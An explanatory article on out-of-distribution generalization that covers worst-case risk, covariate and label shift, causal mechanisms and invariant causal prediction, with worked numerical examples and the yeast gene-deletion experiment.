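# Invariance and stable causal mechanisms as a basis for generalizing to new conditions

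## Why generalizing to new conditions requires an assumption about what stays the same

Out-of-distribution generalization is a predictive model's ability to perform well under conditions that differ from those in which its training data were collected. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation system that learns from United Nations documents but then receives requests from ordinary users, whose sentences are shorter and more colloquial. Standard learning theory does not cover this case because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution. For a model to generalize, something must stay the same between the old and new conditions, but it is difficult to say what. One proposal, from the theory of causation, is that the process producing the outcome stays the same, while incidental associations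 may change. The best-known methods based on this idea are invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization.

### Environments, risk and the worst case

An environment is one set of conditions under which somebody collects data: a hospital, a country, a camera position, a year. Each environment e has its own probability distribution over pairs of an input X and a label Y, the label being the quantity to predict. A loss function ℓ scores how far a prediction f(X) lies from the true label, and the risk of the predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

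Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the examples from all training environments and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss on them.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) compares two common ways to score a predictor over unseen environments. The average-case score is the expected risk when environments are drawn at random from some distribution. The worst-case risk is the maximum of Rᵉ(f) over all environments that may occur, including unseen ones. The two scores can rank models differently. A diagnostic model that errs on 2% of patients in nineteen hospitals and on 60% in a twentieth has an average error of 4.9%, which is better than a model that errs on 8% everywhere,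 but its worst-case error is 60%, compared with 8% for the other model.

Both scores have drawbacks. Eastwood and colleagues object that predictors built for the worst case tend to be too cautious, since the worst case seldom happens. Arjovsky adds that one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum, so that two predictors tie even though one is better everywhere else. He still uses the worst case, mostly because the average requires a probability for every environment that might arise, and people can rarely specify those probabilities. He also concedes that ERM is essentially the best possible method if future environments come from the same pool as the training ones, only the average matters, and nothing else is known about the data, so any improvement on it requires further knowledge.

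### Cows on grass and camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration of the problem. Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network reaches a low training error by labelling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel". It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

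The paper's version has two training environments, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other. Suppose also that half the pictures in each environment show camels, always on sand. The background rule then misclassifies 10% of the pictures in the first environment and 5% in the second, or 7.5% on average. In a new environment where every cow is on a beach, it misclassifies half of all pictures, and if the camels there stand on grass, it misclassifies all of them.

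As Arjovsky points out, a rule based on the animal's shape would make no errors in this story, so ERM would find it with unlimited data. But when data is finite and the network has more parameters than training examples, many rules fit the training set, and the training error gives no reason to prefer the one based on shape.

The beach cows come from real photographs that Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed to a commercial image tagger in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The tagger missed the cow in one photograph and offered only "mammal" in another. The researchers then measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of animal pictures from those locations and 41% from nine new ones with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered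 these figures to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at the new locations, so the backdrop cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also differed between locations.

Newer models still have the fault found in those 2018 networks. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on questions about real images, kept those caused by a misleading association, and built a test from 124 kinds of them. The best of fifteen vision-language models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. Because the test was built from a strong model's mistakes, the score doesn't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

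### Why no method copes with arbitrary change

No method can generalize to every new environment. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a short argument for this. If a classifier of cats and dogs has error rate r, its error rate is 1 − r in a second environment with exactly the same pictures and every label reversed. Either r or 1 − r is at least one half, so in one of the two environments the classifier does no better than a coin toss. Unlabelled pictures from the second environment don't help, because they look just like the pictures from the first.

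The training data cannot rule out an environment in which cats and dogs are reversed. Nobody expects such an environment, but excluding it still requires an assumption. According to Arjovsky, a useful assumption would be weak enough to hold approximately in real problems and strong enough for some algorithm to exploit.

### Covariate shift and label shift

The two most common assumptions each hold one conditional distribution fixed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while P(Y|X), the distribution of the label given the input, stays the same. Under label shift, the distribution of labels changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of the input given the label, stays the same. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) tied the choice between them to the direction of causation. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes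 the label, and label shift when the label causes the input. The second case is common in tasks such as handwriting recognition, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image that a machine must classify as a 7.

Three cases with invented numbers show the difference. In the first, X is smoking and Y is a lung disease. The disease affects 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers in each of two towns, but the towns have different smoking rates. In the second, X is fever and Y is influenza. At each of two clinics, 80% of influenza patients and 10% of other patients have a fever, but influenza is rarer at the second clinic. In the third, X is having grey hair and Y is wearing reading glasses. Neither causes the other, but age causes both. Among people over fifty, 90% have grey hair and 80% wear reading glasses, compared with 10% and 20% of younger people. Within each age group, hair and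 glasses are unrelated.

| Input and label | What changes | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(X=1 given Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, lung disease | Smokers: 20% to 60% | 30% to 30% | 43% to 82% |
| Fever, influenza | Influenza cases: 50% to 10% | 89% to 47% | 80% to 80% |
| Grey hair, glasses | People over fifty: 50% to 10% | 74% to 50% | 74% to 35% |

Covariate shift holds in the smoking case, so a predictor that gives the correct disease rates for smokers and non-smokers in the first town also gives the correct rates in the second. If the predictor needs refitting, one can reweight the training examples by the ratio of new to old input frequencies, which is 3 for smokers and one half for non-smokers.

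Label shift holds in the fever case, and the old predictor fails because it diagnoses influenza in every feverish patient, though most feverish patients at the second clinic have something else. Bayes' rule corrects this by combining the old P(X|Y) with the new label frequencies, which can be calculated without any new diagnoses. At the second clinic 17% of patients have a fever, so if p is the share with influenza, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.17, and p is 10%.

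Neither assumption holds in the third case. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form, in which a hidden variable causes both X and Y, and a change in its distribution can change P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) all at once. Nothing has changed within each age group, but someone whose data omit age cannot make use of that.

How often each case arises depends on the kind of data. People label photographs consistently from one place to the next, so P(Y|X) is fairly steady in computer vision. It is less steady in tables of social and economic records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind. Causes include missing variables and differences in the rule that determines the label, as when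 American states set their own eligibility rules for food stamps.

### Inputs outside the training support

The covariate shift assumption can be nearly useless even when it holds. With the camera traps, a coyote at a new location is still a coyote, so P(Y|X) hardly changed, yet the error rate doubled.

The reason is that no training picture showed the new location's backdrop, so pictures taken there lie outside the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. Reweighting the training data cannot fix this, because an input with zero probability in training and positive probability afterwards would need an infinite weight. A milder form of the problem occurs inside the support. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that learning from finite data favours simple functions that fit well where training inputs are common, and new inputs may be common elsewhere.

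Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 10 and the label always equals the input. Covariate shift guarantees that the function behind the labels has the same value at 15 in every environment, but the data are consistent with that value being 15, 0 or a million. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. Suppose the true function can be any continuous function and the new environments reach some region outside the training support. Then for every predictor and every number c, however large, some model of the world produces exactly the same training distribution but gives the predictor a worst-case risk that exceeds the best achievable by at least c.

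Avoiding this result requires a second assumption, about the function's shape. If the function is a straight line, its values on the support determine it everywhere. A weaker assumption is that its slope is at most K in magnitude. Two functions that agree on the support and meet this condition can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it, so the extra squared error is at most 4K²δ², provided no hidden variable links input and label in the new environments. With K = 1, the bound is 1 at a distance of one half and 100 at a distance of 5, so it is much less useful far from the training data.

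### Structural equation models and interventions

Covariate shift and label shift treat the input as one block. To describe in more detail how environments differ, we need a model of how each variable is generated. A structural equation model has one equation for each variable, called a mechanism, which computes the variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Running the equations in order generates data. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. Every intervention yields a new environment, so we can specify which environments may occur by listing which equations may change. In the grey hair example, only the equation for age changed.

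Arjovsky's thesis has a three-variable example that shows what this buys:

```
X₁ ──────► Y ──────► X₂
                ▲
                β differs between environments

X₁ ← noise
Y  ← X₁ + noise
X₂ ← β·Y + noise
```

All noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂, and the two training environments have β = 10 and β = 20. In both, X₂ is a scaled-up version of Y with relatively little noise, so it is far more informative about Y than the actual cause, X₁. With unlimited data from both environments, ERM with a linear predictor learns about 0.18·X₁ + 0.054·X₂, which has a mean squared error of 0.18. Predicting with X₁ alone gives an error of 1.

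If β changes sign, the ERM predictor can do much worse than X₁ alone. Its error is 4.2 at β = −10 and about 277 at β = −200, while the error of X₁ alone is still 1. More data would not have helped, which makes this case harder than the cow example, where the stable feature was also the best one in training. Minimizing the larger of the two training risks would not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard technical conditions, this amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the two risks (strictly, to finding a stationary point of one), and the predictor that minimizes any such average puts positive weight on X₂.

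If β always stayed between 10 and 20, the ERM predictor's error would never exceed 0.29. Using the stable variable X₁ instead would reduce accuracy to guard against environments that do not occur.

Both of the earlier assumptions fail in this example because P(Y|X₁, X₂) and P(X₁, X₂|Y) both depend on β. But P(Y|X₁) does not depend on β, and it stays fixed under any intervention that doesn't change the equation for Y. Someone with the diagram could see this from it. In practice people have data from a few environments and no diagram, so the question is whether they can still find a stable part of P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) when neither is stable as a whole.

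## Why causal mechanisms are expected to stay stable

In the example above, P(Y|X₁) stayed fixed because the example changed only the equation for X₂. The expectation that real processes also change one equation at a time goes back to economists of the 1930s and 1940s, who kept finding relations that fitted past data well and then stopped holding.

### Autonomy, modularity and independent mechanisms

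In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to illustrate why some relations are more stable than others. One can measure how the car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the pressure on the gas pedal, and the resulting curve may be accurate enough to drive by. But the curve may fail if any working part of the car changes, whereas the laws of friction and thermodynamics will still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the degree that it holds despite changes elsewhere in the system. He called a relation confluent if it results from combining several others, and such a relation can never be more autonomous than the ones it combines.

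In one of Haavelmo's examples, prices rise when banks lend more than they take in as savings, and a higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving. The banks raise the rate whenever lending exceeds saving, so prices and interest rates rise together. An official who took this pattern for a law would expect a higher rate to push prices up, although in this model it holds them down. The pattern is confluent because it depends on the banks' policy, and it disappears when they set rates in some other way. Nobody could tell this from the old records alone, and he concluded that finding autonomous relations takes knowledge of the subject as well as data.

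Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the modern definition of an intervention to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo. To predict what happens if a government holds national income at some level, Haavelmo changed the equation that determines income and kept the equations for consumption and investment. Pearl's own theory defines causal models so that this is always allowed. Each equation describes how one variable would respond if somebody set its causes, and replacing one equation leaves the others intact, a property called modularity. Haavelmo treated autonomy, an equation's ability to keep holding when other things change, as a matter of degree to be judged case by case, while a modular model has it by definition. This makes calculation much easier, but whether any particular real process fits such a model remains an open question.

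The principle of independent causal mechanisms goes a step further. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, state it in terms of the joint distribution of all variables, which a structural equation model splits into one factor per variable:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

Each factor is a mechanism. Under the principle, a change in one factor does not influence the others, a property called modularity. The principle also holds that a change in one factor provides no information about the others. For instance, a researcher cannot learn what smoke does to lungs from data on how many people smoke.

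Schölkopf and colleagues find the principle plausible for RNA splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. The basic process may have changed little during evolution, so a good model from one species could work in another, even though the two species' genetic sequences have different statistics. Splitting the distribution in a non-causal order usually loses this independence. When influenza became rarer in the earlier example, P(fever) and P(influenza | fever) both changed, although only one mechanism had changed.

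### Why predicting from direct causes minimizes worst-case risk

Suppose the label Y follows the equation Y ← f(D, N), where D is the set of its direct causes and N is noise independent of D. New environments may come from any interventions on the other variables, as long as they do not change f or the distribution of N and do not make Y a cause of its own causes.

If the label is Y = f(D, N), where N is independent of D and both f and the distribution of N are the same in every environment, then P(Y|D) is also the same in every environment. When D takes the value d, the label equals f(d, N), and because N is independent of D, the distribution of f(d, N) depends only on f and the distribution of N. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove this result for linear models in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, but the argument doesn't require linearity.

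The second result concerns worst-case risk. Take the squared loss, and let m(d) be the mean of Y given D = d and V(d) its variance. The causal predictor is m. If interventions can set the inputs to any values at all, no predictor has a smaller worst-case risk than m:

1. In any environment, the risk of m is the average of V(D), so it cannot exceed the largest value of V.
2. Let g be any other predictor, which may use all the inputs. For every possible input x, with direct causes d, some intervention fixes all the inputs at exactly x. The label is still f(d, N), so the risk of g in that environment is V(d) + (g(x) − m(d))², which is at least V(d).
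3. Since this is true for every x, the worst-case risk of g is at least the largest value of V.

Arjovsky uses the same kind of environment in his proof. Overwriting the effects of Y with constants removes any information they carry about Y. If V is the same for all d, step 2 also shows that m is the only minimizer, because any g that differs from m somewhere has a higher risk there.

The result also holds for some sets of inputs that are not all causes of Y. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) considers any subset of the inputs for which the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments. It proves that predicting from this subset minimizes the worst-case risk over essentially all distributions that share that conditional. The direct causes form such a subset if nobody intervenes on Y, but there can be others.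 If environments differ only in how X₁ is distributed, then P(Y|X₁, X₂) is stable even when X₂ is an effect of Y, and a predictor can safely use both. Invariant causal prediction searches data for subsets of this kind.

A feature can have a stable relation to the label without causing it. Fever, for example, has a stable relation to influenza across all clinics where influenza is equally common and produces the same symptoms, but it does not cause influenza. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) presents a theorem that any algorithm with guarantees in new environments must encode causal structure, but the proof assumes that a feature with a stable relation to the label is causal.

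### What the causal predictor costs in ordinary conditions

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the worst-case argument with three variables:

```
X₁ ← noise with variance v
Y  ← X₁ + noise with variance v
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1
```

The training environments have v = 10 and v = 20. Strictly speaking, changing the noise in Y changes Y's mechanism. Arjovsky and colleagues allow this within a finite range because the mean of Y given X₁ and the best rule for predicting Y from X₁ both stay the same.

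Someone who knows both inputs has two estimates of Y. The first is X₁, which misses Y by noise of variance v, and the second is X₂, which misses it by noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which gives

Ŷ = X₁/(v + 1) + v·X₂/(v + 1)

with a mean squared error of v/(v + 1). At v = 10 the coefficients are 1/11 and 10/11, and the error is 0.91. The last column of the table shows what happens to the predictors fitted at v = 10 if somebody then sets X₂ to 100.

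| Inputs | Coefficients at v = 10 | Coefficients at v = 20 | Error at v = 10 | Error with X₂ set to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 9,090 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.91 | 8,283 |

After the intervention, the two-variable predictor outputs X₁/11 + 90.9, while Y is still X₁ plus noise. The difference is 10X₁/11 plus noise minus 90.9, and its mean square is 8.3 + 10 + 8,264.5, or about 8,283. This error grows without limit as X₂ is set to larger values. Among linear predictors, only the one that uses X₁ alone has a finite worst-case risk.

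The changing coefficients add little error on their own. At v = 20, the two-variable predictor fitted at v = 10 has an error of 0.99, compared with a best possible error of 0.95. The larger errors come from breaking the link between Y and X₂, which never happened in training.

The causal predictor is therefore safer in the worst case but less accurate in the ordinary case. At v = 10, its error is eleven times that of the two-variable predictor. If v stays at 10 and X₂ gets stuck at 100 in fewer than about one environment in 900, the two-variable predictor still has the lower average error. A milder intervention that only adds a constant to X₂ would have to add more than 3.3 before the causal predictor had the lower error. Christiansen and colleagues point out that in linear models with bounded interventions, predictors other than the causal one can have the smallest worst-case risk.

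Relying on the causal predictor can also involve no loss of accuracy in new environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyze a model in which an effect of Y equals γ·Y plus noise, and each environment draws its own γ at random. If γ is zero on average, a regression on the pooled training data does no better in new environments than the causal predictor, even on average, because it has learned the values of γ in the training environments. If the average of γ is not zero, their result supports the causal predictor only when γ varies enough between environments.

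### Causal and anticausal prediction

Schölkopf and colleagues call prediction causal when the input causes the label and anticausal when the label causes the input. The mechanism is P(Y|X) in causal prediction and P(X|Y) in anticausal prediction. Under the independence of mechanisms, a change in how often the causes occur gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change, so covariate shift is the natural assumption for causal prediction and label shift for anticausal prediction.

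The conditional in the opposite direction is less stable. Suppose Y is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and X is Y plus an error uniformly distributed between −0.25 and 0.25. The mean of X given Y is Y, whatever the distribution of Y. But the best guess of Y from X = 1.1 is 0.925, because Y must lie between 0.85 and 1. If Y could range from 0 to 2, the best guess would be 1.1.

The principle also implies that unlabelled inputs, which give information only about P(X), should not help anyone learn P(Y|X) if X causes Y, but may help if Y causes X (the anticausal direction). Schölkopf and colleagues tested this by sorting datasets from earlier experiments by causal direction. Of 31 regression datasets, they judged seven to be anticausal and nine causal. Unlabelled inputs reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets and usually made little difference in the causal ones. This support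 is modest because the numbers are small and the sorting relied on judgement, although they did it before the analysis. The experiments also compared ways of learning from one distribution, so they don't support the other half of the principle, that mechanisms stay stable when conditions change.

The causal direction of a task is not always clear. Schölkopf and colleagues treat handwriting recognition as anticausal. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students, Eric and Irma, in which Eric disagrees. He argues that in most image datasets, people looked at the pictures and wrote down the labels, so the image caused the label. If annotators do this in nearly the same way everywhere, P(Y|X) is stable. Irma answers that some labels have a different origin. For example, an X-ray may be labeled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient, which was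 not derived from the X-ray.

Much of this dispute is about which variable counts as the label. For example, when a pen stroke could be a 1 or a 7, the probability that an annotator reads it as a 7 may be the same everywhere, but the probability that the writer meant a 7 depends on how often people write sevens. A post office sorting letters needs to know what the writer meant.

If Eric is right, the worst-case theorem is little help with the cows on the beach. The direct cause of the annotator's label is the whole picture, including the grass, so predicting only from direct causes does not exclude any of it. Ordinary training already aims at the stable function P(Y|X), so its failures must come from something else, such as too little data or pictures outside the training support.

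### Changed mechanisms, missing causes and the choice of variables

The most direct objection is that the mechanism of Y can change. Pearl discusses a version from the economist Robert Lucas, who in 1976 blamed the failed forecasts of large economic models on equations that changed along with government policy. Pearl replies that a modeller should include such side effects in the model and then ask about the policy as a whole, rather than about one variable that it targets. This is a fair answer for someone planning a policy, but it is less useful to someone deploying a predictor, who usually doesn't know what changes are coming. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues concede that training data can show whether a relation is stable across the training environments, but not whether it will hold in the next one. They believe that no substantial guarantee is possible without assuming that it will.

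When the assumption fails, the causal predictor can be the worse choice. Suppose that in the three-variable example, with v = 10, the equation for Y becomes Y ← −X₁ + noise. The error of the predictor that uses X₁ alone rises from 10 to 50, but the error of the two-variable predictor rises only from 0.91 to 1.24, because X₂ still tracks Y. Similarly, a symptom may remain a good sign of a disease after the disease's causes have changed.

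A second difficulty is missing causes. Peters and colleagues warn that the distribution of Y may not be stable if the predictor leaves out some of Y's direct causes, even when these are unrelated to the observed ones. Guo and colleagues derive the best predictor for a label that depends on products of its causes. As a simple example of such a label, suppose a patient's response to a drug is three times the dose for carriers of some gene and equal to the dose for everyone else, plus noise. Without genetic data, the best coefficient on the dose is 1.2 where 10% of patients are carriers and 2 where half are.

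A hidden variable that influences both the inputs and the label causes more trouble. Let X ← H + noise and Y ← X + H + noise, where H is hidden, and H and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, but a regression of Y on X gives a slope of 1.5, because H tends to be high when X is high. Setting X at random lowers the regression slope to 1.

*Causality and Generalizability* (2021) examines when the causal function, here the line with slope 1, minimizes worst-case risk. It does if all the interventions cut the link between X and H or, in linear models, if they can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction. Otherwise another function may do better, though it can differ from the causal one only up to a limit that depends on the strength of the hidden influence. For instance, if new environments only add independent noise to X,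 with variance up to 2, the best slope is 1.25. Its worst-case error is 1.75, compared with 2 for the causal slope.

Finally, whether a mechanism is stable depends on how one defines the variables. In the earlier smoking example, 30% of smokers had lung disease in both towns. Suppose half of those smokers used high-tar cigarettes and had a disease rate of 40%, while the other half used low-tar cigarettes and had a rate of 20%. In a town where everyone smokes low-tar cigarettes, the rate would be 20%, although lungs react to tar exactly as before. The stable mechanism connects disease to tar, and smoking is only an indirect cause. As Peters and colleagues note, indirect causes do not guarantee a stable prediction.

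The problem is harder for images because nobody has measured the relevant variables. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that causation operates between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels, so someone would first have to construct suitable variables from the pixels. They also point out that stability can be easier to recognize than causation. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, holds across experiments, yet it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which.

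## Invariant causal prediction: finding causes by testing for stability

Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), which reasons backward from stability to causes. It searches for sets of variables whose relation to the label Y is stable across environments, and uses those sets to infer which variables directly cause Y. The user needs a table of measured variables and a record of each row's environment, but not a causal diagram.

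### The assumption and the procedure

The basic version is linear. It assumes that some set S* of the inputs satisfies

Yᵉ = μ + γ·Xᵉ(S*) + εᵉ

in every environment e, where Xᵉ(S*) stands for the inputs in S*. The constant μ and the coefficients γ are the same everywhere. The noise εᵉ is independent of the inputs in S* and also has the same distribution everywhere, while the inputs themselves may have any distribution. In a linear structural equation model without hidden variables, the direct causes of Y form such a set as long as nobody intervenes on Y.

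The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a subset S of the inputs and regress Y on it.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the differences between Y and the regression's predictions) are the same in all environments.
3. Keep S unless the test rejects this hypothesis at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
4. Do the same for every subset, including the empty one, and output the variables that belong to all the surviving sets. If no set survives, output nothing.

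For the empty set, the regression predicts the mean of Y, so the set survives if the distribution of Y itself doesn't change.

Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. One fits the regression on all environments except one and checks whether its errors on the remaining environment are as small as expected under invariance. The other, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments.

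### Why the output contains only true causes

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable in the output belongs to S*. The proof is short:

1. The hypothesis that S* is stable is true by assumption, and a valid test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α.
2. If the test keeps S*, then S* is one of the sets in the intersection. An intersection lies inside each of its sets, so the output lies inside S*.
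3. The output therefore lies inside S* with probability at least 1 − α.

Only the test of S* matters here, so we don't need to correct for the number of subsets. Wrongly keeping an unstable set can only shrink the intersection, so a weak test finds fewer causes but does not create false discoveries.

The proof also doesn't require knowing which inputs the interventions changed, how many, or how, provided the equation for Y and its noise stayed the same. This is useful in biology, where a treatment aimed at one gene often affects others. The guarantee also holds if the data are divided poorly into environments, as long as the division does not depend on Y or on anything Y affects. Merging environments that differ can only make the method miss causes.

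Peters and colleagues use this freedom on a dataset of 4,739 American high-school pupils, where Y is whether the pupil later completed a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college. Of the 8,192 subsets of variables, 1,565 passed the stability test. At the 90% level, only two variables had a clear effect: a high achievement-test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Nobody could check these findings by experiment. They would be in doubt if, say, ambitious families tended to settle near colleges, since the dataset has no measure of ambition.

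### A worked example

Consider three variables:

```
X₁ ← noise with variance v
Y  ← X₁ + noise with variance 1
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance w
```

The table gives the regression coefficients, followed by the residual variance, for each subset of inputs. It assumes unlimited data.

| Inputs | v = 1, w = 1 | v = 4, w = 1 | v = 1, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance 2 | variance 5 | variance 2 |
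| X₁ | 1; variance 1 | 1; variance 1 | 1; variance 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67; variance 0.67 | 0.83; variance 0.83 | 0.33; variance 1.33 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5, 0.5; variance 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5; variance 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2; variance 0.8 |

Suppose the two environments differ only in v, which rises from 1 to 4. The sets {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass the invariance test, and their intersection is {X₁}, the true cause.

Now suppose the environments differ only in w. The set {X₁} passes the test again, but so does the empty set, because the distribution of Y has not changed. The output is therefore empty. It is not wrong, since it doesn't identify any variable as a cause, but it gives the user no information.

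A surviving set can still predict badly in new conditions. When only v changes, the set {X₁, X₂} passes the test, and its predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 has a mean squared error of 0.5 in both environments, half that of X₁ alone. But this predictor's error is (1 + w)/4, so it reaches 1 at w = 3 and 25 at w = 99, while the error of X₁ alone stays at 1. The test showed that the relation is stable when v changes, which is no evidence that it is stable when w changes. Taking the intersection of the surviving sets protects the causal claim, but the most accurate surviving set can still fail as a predictor when w changes.

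Predicting from the method's output isn't always safe either. When only w changes, the output is empty, so a person relying on it would use no inputs and predict the mean of Y. If v later rose to 4, the error would be 5.

### Which environments reveal the causes

With unlimited data, adding environments can only enlarge the output, and a single environment always gives an empty one. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all the direct causes in linear models with normally distributed noise under any of three conditions:

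- Every input has an environment in which somebody sets that input alone to a fixed value other than its usual mean.
- Every input has an environment in which its noise alone shifts or changes in variance.
- There are only two environments, but in the second one the noise of every input shifts or changes in scale by its own random amount.

A further theorem shows that one intervention can be enough. It must act on a direct cause that all the other direct causes influence directly and that influences none of them. The model's coefficients must also not happen to cancel out.

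*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives an exact rule for the case where all variables are observed and no effects cancel. A direct cause of Y appears in the ideal output if and only if either the environments change its mechanism or it directly influences another direct or indirect cause of Y whose mechanism the environments change.

This rule can fail to find any causes in a causal chain. Suppose rainfall determines soil moisture, soil moisture determines crop yield, and regions differ only in rainfall. Given either rainfall or soil moisture alone, the region makes no difference to the yield. Both single-variable sets therefore pass the test, but they share no variable, so the output is empty even though the regions' yields clearly differ.

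More varied environments reduce this ambiguity but do not remove it. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that under two conditions on the environments, the stable sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects, direct or indirect. Many sets can meet this description, because they can also include other variables that are not effects of Y. The direct causes are the smallest such set, so identifying them requires choosing the smallest stable set or intersecting all the stable sets.

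### The gene-deletion experiment

Peters and colleagues tested ICP on yeast data. Biologists had measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. The researchers took each gene in turn as Y and searched for genes that influence it.

The researchers also used the deletion strains to check their predictions. If gene A influences gene B, B's activity should change in the strain that lacks A. To avoid testing a prediction on a strain used to make it, they divided the deletions into three blocks and made predictions about the genes in each block from the other two. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene, Y, since that deletion was an intervention on Y. A prediction counted as correct if B's activity in the strain lacking A fell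 in the lowest or highest 1% of its distribution in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of random pairs meet this standard.

ICP reported eight pairs that the deletions could check, and six were correct. None of the alternative methods had more than two correct pairs among its top eight. ICP's success rate depended on the settings. A different way of preselecting candidate genes gave five correct pairs out of eight, and a looser requirement on how well the model fitted gave nine out of 21. These rates are all far above chance, though they are based on few pairs.

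The researchers had set the significance level to keep the chance of even one false finding at about 1%, so the two false findings suggest that the assumptions did not hold exactly. The researchers list several possible explanations, including nonlinear relations, hidden variables and deletions that disturbed other parts of the gene network. A finding counted as false might also be correct, because the check used only one measurement per deletion.

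Eight pairs is also very few, since by the 9.2% figure roughly 800,000 of the nine million possible pairs would count as effects. Many of these must be indirect effects, which ICP does not look for, and the researchers considered only ten candidate causes for each gene. Still, the experiment supports using ICP to find a few fairly reliable leads, but not to map a network.

Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues repeated the exercise on the same data with a stricter standard in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (2016). A pair counted as correct only if, after the deletion, both genes showed activity outside the range seen in all the other relevant samples. About 0.1% of pairs meet this standard. The researchers ranked ICP's findings by how often they recurred in random subsamples of the data. The top four were all correct, as were seven of the top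 twenty, whereas 25 random guesses would include 0.03 correct pairs on average.

Simulations test the guarantee more cleanly because the true causes are known. Peters and colleagues simulated linear models in 100 settings. ICP kept the rate of false selections within the guaranteed 5%, while every other method exceeded 40% in some settings. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for another method, LiNGAM.

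### Nonlinear relations

Linear ICP can lose its guarantee if the true relations are curved. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, construct a case where it selects an effect of Y:

```
X₁ ← environment + noise
Y  ← X₁ + 0.5·X₁² + noise
X₂ ← 0.5·X₁² − X₁ + Y + noise
```

All noise terms are independent and normal with the same variance. A linear regression of Y on X₁ alone changes with the environment, because the curve is steeper where X₁ is larger. But substituting the equation for Y into the one for X₂ gives X₂ = X₁² plus two noise terms, so including X₂ lets a linear model account for the quadratic term in Y. The linear predictor X₁ + 0.5·X₂ has the same residual distribution in every environment, and {X₁, X₂} is the only set that passes the invariance test. ICP then wrongly reports X₂ as a cause. This error is possible but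 not typical, because it requires carefully tuned coefficients.

The nonlinear version replaces the comparison of coefficients with a test of the more general hypothesis that Y is independent of the environment given the inputs in S. The rest of the procedure and the proof stay the same. But no test of this hypothesis is both valid and useful without further assumptions. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six tests. One that did well fits a flexible curve to the pooled data and then compares the residuals between environments.

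In their simulations, all six tests kept false selections near or below 5% but often missed causes. Each output's score was the number of variables it shared with the true set of causes, divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets, so a perfect output scores 1. The best scores were about a third for a variable with one direct cause and about a tenth for a variable with three.

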